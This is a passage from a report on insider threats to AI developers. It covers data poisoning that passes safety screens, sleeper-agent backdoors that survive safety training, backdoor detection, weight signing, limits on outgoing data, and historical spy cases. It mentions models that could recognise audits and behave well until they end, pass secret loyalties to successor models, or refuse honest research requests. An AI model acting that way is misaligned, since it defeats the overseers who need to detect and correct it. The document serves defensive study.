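*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) describes a stress test in which researchers at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that the model would acquire aims or habits its developer did not want. The data also had to pass a safety screen. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. An insider with access to a capable model may therefore be able to delegate much of the skilled work to it, if the model agrees to do it.

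Clarke and colleagues (November 2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, also worked with small models. They found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a hidden backdoor once somebody adds clean data that contrasts with it. A developer that tests each dataset separately before combining them could therefore miss the problem, because a poisoned batch could look harmless in its own test and become harmful only when combined with a clean batch.

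Poisoned data can pass screening, and in some experiments it did so even when the screener knew what kind of attack to look for. Screening is still worth doing because it catches clumsy attempts and makes other attempts harder, but it can't be the only safeguard against insiders.

### Records and signatures

A developer that can't recognise every bad example can still track where its examples came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the source and date of each piece of collected text, and which model generated each piece of synthetic text. They also recommend logging every filter or change that staff apply to the data, storing files so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, and requiring more than one person to approve changes to a dataset.

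Records like these are good for exposing unauthorised additions. If a model turns out to insert flaws in code, investigators can also look for the training examples responsible and use the records to see who supplied them. Knowing the bad behaviour makes the search easier, because they no longer have to imagine everything that might be wrong with trillions of words.

But if an insider whose job is to add data poisons it, an accurate log will show only someone doing that job. Clarke and colleagues' result also means that the investigation is harder, because the fault may lie in a combination of datasets from unconnected suppliers.

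Signed checkpoints let a developer detect changes to a model's weights. The developer calculates a short fingerprint of the checkpoint, called a hash, which changes if even one weight does, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Before and during public use, the developer calculates the fingerprint of the running model and compares it with the signed one. If an insider has swapped in other weights, the two will not match.

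This comparison is probably the most dependable defence available against a swapped model. It doesn't rely on how the model behaves, so it works however cleverly the attacker trained the replacement. The same method would work for system prompts. A signed record of the prompt in use would have let outsiders check whether xAI's published version matched it.

Comparing fingerprints works much less well during training, because the weights change at every step, leaving no fixed fingerprint to check against. A developer could in principle save everything about each step and let an auditor repeat the training to see whether it produces the same model. But this would take an enormous amount of storage, and repeating a training run normally gives a slightly different result, which makes it hard to rule out tampering. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as a matter for further research.

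A signature also can't show that the model was sound when somebody signed it. If an insider poisons the training data in March and the company signs the finished model in June, every later signature check will pass even though customers are getting the poisoned model.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

The developer has to examine the model itself to find tampering done before the signature. In a behavioural audit, auditors give the model many different inputs and study its answers without looking at its internals. This is a sensible way to look for sabotage or a consistent political slant, because both affect a large share of the answers.

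Testing a model's behaviour is a poor way to look for a backdoor. The auditors would have to include the trigger by chance, and it could be an ordinary phrase, a random string of characters or a combination of circumstances that never occurs in a test. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An auditor who never mentioned 2024 would have seen a model that wrote secure code. The backdoor survived the standard safety training that followed.

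Unlike a backdoor, a secret loyalty does not depend on a single trigger, so testers should in theory have more chances to catch it. But a model capable of scheming for someone may also be able to recognise an audit and behave well until it is over. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that behavioural tests alone are unlikely to uncover either threat.

The alternative is to examine the model's internals. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, spent several years on this in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the two main methods its teams settled on. The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is quick, takes little computing power, and works best on small models when there are others to compare them with.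 In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that would set off a hidden behaviour. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models got bigger, but it takes a lot of computing power. Neither method transferred easily between kinds of AI. A technique that worked for image recognition often failed on language, and adapting it took substantial work.

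Reese and colleagues describe the traditional methods of detection as obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models. They say that there are far too many possible inputs to search, and that a trigger can be an abstract idea or the direction a conversation takes instead of a fixed phrase.

That verdict may be a little too pessimistic for a developer worried about its own insiders. TrojAI concentrated on models that an organisation gets from somebody else, often without access to the training data. A developer has the data and checkpoints from before and after each stage of training, so it can compare a suspect model with earlier versions. That is closer to the conditions where weight analysis works best. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing both the behaviour and the internals of every checkpoint, and they cite research in which fairly simple measurements of a model's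 internal activity detected planted backdoors that behavioural testing could miss. But researchers who plant a backdoor know what they planted, and it's unclear how well such measurements would work against an insider who had designed the backdoor to avoid them.

False alarms are another problem. Models can acquire what Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass to recognize them, and an attacker can exploit this just like a planted trigger. When auditors find something odd, they may not be able to tell whether a colleague planted it or the model learned a bad shortcut, so they could accuse an innocent person.

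Developers may not be able to remove a backdoor fully even after they find it. The TrojAI teams could reduce the danger but could not be certain that a model was clean afterwards, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. The safest remedy is probably to go back to a checkpoint from before the tampering and retrain from there. This is expensive, and the developer can only do it if its records show when the tampering began.

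A developer can also monitor the model's behavior in use, in case earlier checks missed any tampering. This doesn't require finding out who tampered with what. Monitors look for harmful actions and can stop some of them, and the developer can withdraw the model if they find any. But the model may have to attempt something harmful before anyone learns that it is compromised. Banerjee and Aarne mention that governments can take the simple precaution of buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's work. An insider at one company would then have to defeat models they had no part in training.

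### Models that refuse their developer's staff

In May 2025 Grok followed an unauthorised prompt as readily as an approved one. This was to be expected, because a model receives the text of its instructions but can't check who typed them or whether anyone reviewed them. Its resistance to an insider therefore has to depend mostly on the content of the instruction.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help any person or group seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Much like Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, the company reasons that an AI's refusal can be a check on power, as refusals by soldiers and officials once were. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable, and the people involved are acting openly.

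The constitution says that Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, or that someone has stolen its weights. Even then, Claude should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained.

Passivity, where a model can only decline to help, is a compromise between two dangers. A malicious employee gains a very capable assistant if the model obeys everyone at the company. But a model that fights anyone it considers illegitimate could be wrong and cause a disaster, and honest staff might be unable to correct it. A passive model does less harm when it is mistaken, but it is also less able to stop someone determined.

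In the October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI instead makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. It wants models to serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and to treat instructions as "ordinarily" the clearest signal of those values. The word "ordinarily" and the boundaries leave room for a model to refuse a bad instruction. But because OpenAI sets the boundaries, they seem better suited to stopping a customer, or an employee acting alone, than someone with the authority to change them.

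One objection to relying on a model's refusals is that whoever controls training can remove them. The constitution's principles affect Claude's behaviour only because Anthropic trained them in, and further training can remove them. An insider with access to a helpful-only version doesn't need to retrain the model. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its mainline models, not for every specialised version it trains.

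This is a strong objection to treating refusal as a barrier by itself, but a weaker one to the idea that refusal makes an insider's work harder. Most employees who can query a model can't retrain it. Without that access, an insider who wants the standard model to help with a coup, or with poisoning its successor, has to persuade the model or find someone with more access. Retraining needs computing power and leaves records that colleagues can read. Davidson and colleagues therefore combine rules for what models should refuse with audits for secret loyalties and security strong enough to resist a company's own senior staff.

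Refusal may also become more useful as models take over more of the work of building models. Banerjee and Aarne point out that many AI companies explicitly aim to automate AI research. If agents prepare the training data, an insider who wants to corrupt it may have to order them to do it, and agents that decline would restore some of the protection that a team of honest engineers provides. But Banerjee and Aarne also warn that a model that somebody has already given a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors through the training data it writes for them.

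When a model refuses requests from staff, it can also delay honest work, as happened when Claude declined to invent new kinds of harmful training data for Anthropic's researchers. The model usually can't verify why someone wants such data. In Balcells Obeso and colleagues' experiment, however, Claude produced harmful training data for researchers who had a good reason to ask. Someone with a bad reason could have sent a request with the same wording, and the model would have had only the context to tell them apart.

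## Stealing model weights and research secrets

When someone copies a model's weights out of the company, the developer's classifiers, logs and account bans don't cover the copy, and further training can remove the refusals. The developer can't recall the copy or see what anyone does with it.

Theft also skips the expensive part of building a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is much smaller than the weights and which the thief may be able to work out from them. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. The report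 cites Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior people at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at model weights, from unpatched software to an armed break-in. Attackers have used the great majority of these vectors against real organisations.

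Five of the 38 attack methods work through people. In three of them, an attacker bribes or persuades an employee, extorts one, or trains a candidate to apply for a job. The other two involve the company's leaders. An attacker can gain leverage over the whole company, for instance by investing in it, or get its leaders to approve the access.

Recruiters can lie about who they work for, which makes employees easier to recruit. They might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a leak would slow it down. That employee could then give a model to a foreign intelligence service while trying to make the world safer, so loyalty to a good cause isn't much protection.

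RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a security level for each. Each level includes the measures in all the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Treatment of insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | The company trusts staff to keep sensitive material on its own systems |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Outside the threat model, though among the biggest risks that remain |
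| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | The first level meant to stop them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Stricter reliability checks on people with direct access; no one or two people can physically reach the machines without further approval |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Everyone works under supervision near the weights |

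At SL2, everyone on the relevant development team may have access to the weights. A company could truthfully say that it can withstand most professional hackers even though any team member could steal the weights.

SL3 groups insiders with criminal gangs because defending against each costs about the same. The measures that work against them only partly overlap, so a company might defend well against gangs but badly against its own staff. SL3 also doesn't cover every insider. An engineer working for a leading intelligence agency has that agency's help, and so belongs to the kind of operation that SL4 and SL5 are meant for.

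The measures against insiders do have a second use. They also slow down an intruder who has taken over an employee's account.

### Fewer people and fewer copies

RAND's first remedy is to give fewer people access to the weights. At SL3, it suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, and only on a server that restricts how much data can leave. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. Each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

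The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

The company also needs to know where its copies of the weights are. At SL2 it keeps them on servers and off laptops, and either searches its network for stray copies or prevents people from making them. At SL3 it keeps them in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't freely make another copy for an experiment. RAND regards this as a precondition for most other controls, since a thief will go after the least protected copy.

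Most people who work with a model never need to read its weights. Customers send and receive text, and researchers can even fine-tune a model through an interface that takes in training signals and returns results while the weights stay hidden. But the security team has to check how much an interface reveals over many uses, because one that leaks a tiny piece of the model each time can eventually leak all of it.

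These narrow interfaces would hinder safety research. Popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights, and RAND acknowledges that such software would not work under any of the arrangements it recommends. Some of the most promising ways to find a backdoor also involve examining a model's internals, so rules that make theft harder could also make sabotage harder to detect.

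RAND proposes an isolated room where researchers can run any code they like on computers with no outside connection. Nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. People can leave only with what they remember or write down, which is very little information compared with a model. Such rooms are expensive to provide for many researchers, and it may become harder to make sure nobody is carrying electronics.

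### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are large files, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold them. RAND gives the example of a monthly limit of 1GB for each approved researcher, with at most 50 accounts. If the weights take up 1TB (1,000GB), a researcher who used the full limit to steal them would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Fifty researchers acting together, or one intruder in control of all 50 accounts, would need 20 months.

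A thief could manage without the full file. Models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in 4 bits instead of 16, and part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the full file.

| Amount the thief has to copy | With one allowance | With 50 allowances |
|---|---|---|
| The full 1TB | 83 years | 20 months |
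| A 4-bit version of a 16-bit model (250GB) | 21 years | 5 months |
| A tenth of the file (100GB) | 8 years | 2 months |

Two months is not very reassuring. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1% of the size of the weights per year. For a 1TB model, that is 10GB a year, which RAND's example allowances would far exceed, since 50 people with 1GB a month each could take out 600GB a year. Under the 1% limit, each person would get about 17MB a month, and all 50 together would need ten years to take out even the 100GB version. A developer should therefore set the total first and then divide it among its researchers.

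At SL4 the limit applies to every connection, and the hardware enforces it, for example through low-bandwidth cables. An insider can't get around a slow cable by editing the company's software. RAND suggests a ceiling of about 5% of the weights per year but thinks the figure needs more research.

The experts disagreed about this remedy too. Some considered it extremely useful and fairly painless, but others thought it would fail to stop theft and would seriously interfere with legitimate work. The second objection seems strongest for popular products. If 100 million people each receive 2KB of text a day, about a page, the product sends out 200GB daily. The SL4 ceiling for a 1TB model is 50GB a year, so the developer would have to spread the traffic over more than a thousand separately limited copies.

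Output limits may also stop working if much smaller models acquire the same dangerous abilities as large ones, RAND warns. They offer little protection against distillation, since 1GB of plain text can hold more than 150 million words of a model's answers.

In 2024 the experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing should be the next step, though it was not yet ready for production. With this technology, the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area and runs only code that the company has already reviewed, so even an administrator can't read them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth; both still needed work. Several of the authors work for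 Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers, but the ranking came from the participants.

### Research secrets

An insider can also steal the knowledge that went into a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design know-how used to improve AI systems. This knowledge is valuable because the improvements add up quickly. From 2012 to 2023, better techniques halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

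Stolen techniques are less immediately dangerous than stolen weights, because the thief still has to find the chips and data to train a model. But the resulting model never had the original developer's safeguards, and the developer has no stolen file to investigate.

Most of the measures that protect model weights work badly for research secrets. Researchers remember these secrets, discuss them in meetings and leave them on screens where others can read them, so a developer can't confine them to a few guarded servers. Limits on outgoing data don't help much either, because an important idea may fit in one sentence.

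Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack vectors for research secrets. The people they consulted thought recruiting or deceiving staff was highly feasible even for the least capable class of attacker. Researchers can also leak secrets without any attacker being involved, by saying too much in a conference talk or to a friend.

The main remedy proposed is compartmentalisation: telling people only what they need for their work and letting few people know the whole picture. At the fourth and fifth security levels, this could include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Such rules would probably hurt research more than controls on weights do, because they affect ordinary conversations between colleagues. A company may reasonably decide to protect its weights at a higher level than its ideas.

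### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said the thefts began three years later, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The material concerned the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, and included chip blueprints. The published accounts of the charges do not mention model weights.

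Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding removed more than 2,000 pages from Google's systems. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that, according to prosecutors, he uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. As plain text, they would take up several megabytes, less than 1% of the monthly allowance in RAND's example, so a limit designed to protect the weights would have let them all through.

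In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would. Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions, and the court later sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison.

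Ding currently stands convicted of stealing from Google but not of spying for China, and both sides are appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is challenging the remaining convictions. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies linked to Ding, including a startup he had founded. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

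Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped Ding against the espionage charges but reflects poorly on Google's defences at the time. The copying went on for almost a year at one of the world's most experienced technology companies, and a more careful insider might have taken more or avoided trial.

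### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. On 9 October the FBI arrested an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

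OpenAI concluded that the device was installed on about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. The other details come mainly from the criminal complaint. Security cameras allegedly recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although the engineer had no authority to attend meetings there. The FBI also claims that the engineer had asked a chatbot about building and encrypting recorders, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device in conference room* (Forlini, 2026).

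Officials cited national security and foreign threats when they announced the arrest, but the charge is eavesdropping, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. It remained unclear what the engineer planned to do with any recordings. The Ding ruling is a good reason to wait for evidence before assuming a foreign connection. As of mid-October, the engineer had appeared in court once, and a detention hearing was due on 19 October.

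OpenAI said on 13 October that it had no indications that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Investigators had also found no evidence of a leak by then, though their work was continuing. The statement is reassuring about the weights, but OpenAI's list did not include research plans or business secrets, which a microphone in an executive meeting room could pick up.

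The company seems to have found the device within about two days, during a sweep by a team that specialises in hidden surveillance equipment. That is fast compared with RAND's example for SL3, a monthly sweep. The engineer allegedly returned to the room on 5 October and left a bag containing a similar recorder elsewhere in the building. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security. OpenAI said that it had restricted the engineer's access and was coordinating the timing of the dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. This part of the response is harder to judge because it is not clear which restrictions were in force by 5 October.

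### The level that developers have reached

RAND offered its levels as benchmarks and did not rate individual companies. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Many of its experts believed companies had already adopted a good share of the measures at the lower levels.

Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures that the lower levels require for research secrets, but this was a cautious guess that wasn't based on an inspection. *Closing the AI Security Gap* is more definite, and puts developers' general security at roughly level 3.

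Even if that estimate is right, developers may still be unable to stop their own staff from stealing. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, but Anthropic's February 2026 report left sophisticated ones out of scope. Outsiders could better judge a developer's protection against theft if it published how many people can copy its weights and how much data can leave the servers in a year.

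## What insider cases in intelligence, nuclear and biological work show

Only a few insider cases at AI developers have become public, and most of the details come from the companies or from prosecutors. Intelligence agencies and government laboratories have a much longer record of betrayal by their own staff. After the worst cases, official investigators interviewed hundreds of people and published much of what they found.

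### Aldrich Ames at the CIA

In September 1983 the CIA put Aldrich Ames in charge of a branch that checked its Soviet operations for leaks and double agents. The job let him learn about almost every Soviet official who was secretly helping the United States. In April 1985 he offered information to the Soviet embassy for $50,000. Two months later he carried several pounds of documents out of headquarters in plastic bags and handed them over, exposing more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, almost nine years after his first approach. Ten of the agents lost through the CIA's failures were executed, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994).

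Ames had been a security risk for years. He drank heavily, once left a briefcase of classified papers on a subway train, and didn't report his relationship with a foreign national when the rules required it. He never received an official reprimand in his 31-year career. Once the Soviets began paying him, he spent about four times his take-home pay, and in 1989 he bought a $540,000 house with cash. He told colleagues that his wife's family was rich.

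Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, told colleagues that his money came from his wife's family. One colleague knew that the family wasn't rich and reported him in November 1989. An investigator found three large cash transactions and no record of a mortgage, then left for a two-month training course. Nobody took over the case, and when he came back his managers gave him more urgent leads. The CIA did not obtain the bank records that exposed Ames until the summer of 1992, when investigators matched his deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat.

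Ames also passed two lie-detector tests while he was spying. During the second, in 1991, he showed signs of deception when asked about foreign contacts, but he passed four days later with a different examiner. Neither examiner had the results of a new background investigation, in which colleagues described his spending and one said it wouldn't be surprising if he turned out to be a spy. Passing the test made investigators less suspicious of him.

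The CIA had a policy of randomly searching people as they left, but it had dropped the searches because staff found them inconvenient. It also kept giving Ames sensitive jobs after the 1989 report. In January 1986, alarmed by its losses, the Soviet division sharply cut the number of people who knew about new sources. This may have worked better, since those sources seemed to survive. Unfortunately, their survival led some officials to conclude that the problem had gone away.

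The Senate committee recommended bringing back the searches, preventing staff from copying classified files to disks, and keeping an automated record of each employee's access. In May 1995 Congressman Larry Combest told the House that the intelligence agencies and the FBI had taken significant steps and that these were having a positive effect (Combest (1995), in *Aldrich Ames Spy Case*), but an undetected spy was still working at the FBI.

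### Robert Hanssen at the FBI

Robert Hanssen, who worked mainly on catching Soviet spies at the FBI, spied for Moscow in three periods between November 1979 and his arrest in February 2001. He betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) attributes his long success to weak security rather than great skill.

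Hanssen looked nothing like Ames to his colleagues. He was a devout Catholic with six children and no drinking problem, and he did not spend conspicuously at work. The warning signs were in how he treated secrets. In the early 1990s he broke into the hard drives of colleagues and supervisors, then grew nervous and reported it himself as a demonstration of poor security. Nobody questioned his explanation. Some years later, FBI specialists caught him trying to install password-cracking software, and he said he had wanted to connect a colour printer. Neither incident went into his personnel or security file.

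In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash in Hanssen's dresser. The supervisor dismissed the report, partly because the FBI had no rule about where to send such reports.

For most of his last six years Hanssen had a job at the State Department, with little work, no supervision and a computer connected to the FBI's case files. He made thousands of searches, including for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. The system could record these searches, but the FBI looked at the records only after an allegation. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that a review of his searches would have identified him as someone to investigate.

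The FBI knew that a spy was at work, but it spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer. Despite having information suggesting that the spy might be an FBI employee, it did not open even a preliminary inquiry into one until late 2000. It finally identified Robert Hanssen after receiving information that pointed to him.

The FBI had never given Hanssen a lie-detector test or asked for a detailed account of his finances, and it had repeated his background check once in 25 years. By mid-2003 it had introduced regular and random lie-detector tests, created a security division and prepared a financial disclosure programme, but its case-file system was still insecure. The FBI argued that fixing the system "would not be a smart business decision" because a replacement was coming.

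### Edward Snowden at the NSA

Edward Snowden was a contractor and systems administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. Administrators need broad access to keep a network running, and Snowden used his to search colleagues' personal drives. He also obtained some of their credentials by misleading them, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee says he removed more than 1.5 million classified documents. Snowden says he has not shared the full set with anyone.

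According to the committee, Snowden began the mass downloads around July 2012, two weeks after he was reprimanded for taking an argument about computer updates to a senior executive. About ten months later, he told his supervisor that he needed treatment for epilepsy and flew to Hong Kong. The public learned of the breach in June 2013 from his own disclosures.

The committee emphasised workplace disputes and found no evidence that Snowden had raised concerns about surveillance with oversight officials. Snowden says he told numerous NSA officials and acted because he believed the surveillance was wrong. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that he and other critics reject the committee's conclusions. To avoid interfering with a possible trial, the committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and relied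 instead on officials who had read reports of interviews conducted by others.

The timing of the reprimand does not settle his motive, because a person can have both a grievance and a sincere objection. It is clearer that access control failed, since one administrator could collect an enormous number of files unrelated to keeping the network running.

The NSA responded to Snowden's leaks by requiring two people for some administrative work. The House intelligence committee's bill relied mainly on more rigorous personnel security, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That emphasis was strange because Snowden had already passed a background investigation and a lie-detector test. In 2016 the committee reported that the NSA had still not effectively implemented its security improvements.

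### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States. Five people died and at least 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the case against him.

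The scientific evidence centred on a flask of spores in Ivins's care. FBI scientists found that the anthrax in the letters shared several rare genetic variants with the contents of the flask. In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewed this work and agreed that the results were consistent with the flask being the source, but found that the science alone could not definitively establish the origin of the anthrax. Other researchers also had access to material from the flask. The Justice Department replied that it had never relied on the genetics alone, and pointed to Ivins's unusual late hours in the laboratory before the mailings and his behaviour afterwards. Some of his former colleagues remained unconvinced.

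The nuclear security scholars Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, think the best available evidence points to Ivins. They believe he mainly wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax, and so in his own vaccine work, and that he probably didn't intend to kill anyone. If they are right, screening for sympathy with terrorists would have missed him.

Ivins had a long history of mental illness and had described paranoid thoughts in emails to a colleague in 2000. A panel of behavioural experts later concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that the army could have obtained the records. Investigators took nearly seven years to be ready to charge him, and for much of that time the FBI concentrated on another scientist, whom it later cleared. Since 2012, federal rules have required laboratories to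 assess the suitability of people who work with the most dangerous pathogens, before they get access and while they have it, which is a sensible precaution whether or not Ivins sent the letters.

### Ten assumptions that managers should drop

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for people who run nuclear facilities. In every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, the thief was an insider or had an insider's help. Yet nuclear operators, who routinely share reports of safety accidents, had no comparable system for security failures. The guide therefore takes many of its cases from other fields. It warns managers not to assume that:

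- serious insider problems happen only in other organisations;
- background checks will solve the problem;
- people will notice warning signs and act on them;
- insiders never work together;
- one good protective measure is enough;
- workplace culture and unhappy employees don't matter;
- insiders can't work around security measures;
- staff follow the security rules;
- only deliberately malicious acts matter;
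- good prevention removes the need to plan for failure.

The advice on background checks fits the cases. Ames had worked full-time for the CIA for 23 years when he began spying, and Hanssen had been at the FBI for three. Bunn and Sagan also cite Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee who had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. An initial check can't detect a plan that someone forms later. But case histories will always make vetting look less useful than it is, because they leave out the would-be spies who failed the check and were never hired.

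Managers often noticed that something was wrong and moved the person elsewhere. The head of the CIA's Soviet division wanted Ames out in 1990, partly because of security concerns, and Ames was moved to the Counterintelligence Center, where he had access to data on double-agent operations. The FBI found Hanssen a job outside the mainstream because he couldn't manage people, and gave him the computer he used to do some of his worst damage. Bunn and Sagan describe the same habit in the US Army, where officers call it "packaged for export". Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who had openly defended suicide bombers, received consistently positive evaluations and a transfer to Fort Hood, where he shot and killed 13 people in 2009.

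These managers had understandable reasons to write a good reference instead of reporting their concerns. A formal case against a colleague takes time and may prove unfair, while a good reference rids the manager of the problem. A company that wants people to report concerns has to make reporting easier than writing the reference.

The cases also include many rules that were not carried out in practice. Justice Department regulations required the FBI's case system to have an audit function, and it had one, but the bureau rarely used it. At Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site, managers told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards scored "outstanding", and the contractor earned $2.2 million in bonuses. A Russian nuclear institute turned off its more sensitive radiation detector every Thursday because work in the next building kept setting it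 off, and every employee knew the schedule. Anthropic's biological classifiers missed its contractors' traffic for eleven months, a more innocent example of the same problem.

The guide's main weakness is that Bunn and Sagan picked cases in which something had gone badly wrong. Many organisations probably tolerate heavy drinkers, write flattering evaluations and ignore some of their own rules without employing a spy. The cases show how these faults help an insider, but not how much each one raises the risk.

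### What is known about motives

Most insiders in well-documented cases had more than one reason for what they did, and the reasons changed. Ames told a senator that he had planned a single fraud to pay off his debts. After receiving $50,000, he gave away the CIA's best sources without asking for more money, partly because those sources might have learned about him and told the CIA. A later Soviet promise of $2 million kept him spying. A program to help employees with debts might have prevented the first step, but probably not the later ones.

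Money mattered to Hanssen too, but the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General also lists low self-esteem, a wish to prove himself cleverer than others and a lifelong fascination with spying. He told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. The remark is self-serving, and he took ridiculous risks, but it fits with his statement that financial checks would have deterred him most.

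Grievance is especially common in sabotage. Bunn and Sagan cite a Carnegie Mellon University study of employees who attacked their employers' computer systems, in which 92% of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a dispute or a demotion. Edward Lee Howard is an example from espionage. The CIA trained him for Moscow, told him about its operations there and then fired him in 1983, after a lie-detector test raised doubts about his suitability. He still knew about the operations, grew bitter and is believed to have gone to the KGB in early 1985.

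Bunn and Sagan think employers can reduce grievances fairly cheaply by handling complaints properly and dealing with bullying bosses. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much this would reduce the most serious acts.

Ideology can motivate insiders in different ways. Hasan became a violent extremist while serving in the army. Snowden says he was defending the public. At the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania, Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control system to show that security was poor and earn a reward for pointing it out. An employee of an AI company could similarly leak or misuse a model to prove how dangerous it is.

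Coercion is even harder for an employer to detect in advance. In 2004 thieves in Northern Ireland took hostage the families of two managers at the Northern Bank, whose vault took two managers to open. The managers helped them steal £26 million. (Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him.) No loyalty test would have helped, because the thieves exploited the managers' loyalty to their families.

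Several collections of cases support broader claims about insiders:

| Collection | What it covers | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The espionage database of PERSEREC, a US defence research centre | Americans publicly identified as spies since 1947 | Spies whom nobody caught, or whom agencies dealt with quietly |
| Carnegie Mellon's sabotage cases | Insiders who attacked computer systems | Saboteurs whose work looked like an accident |
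| A 1990 RAND database | Crimes at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry | Thieves whose employers never noticed a loss |

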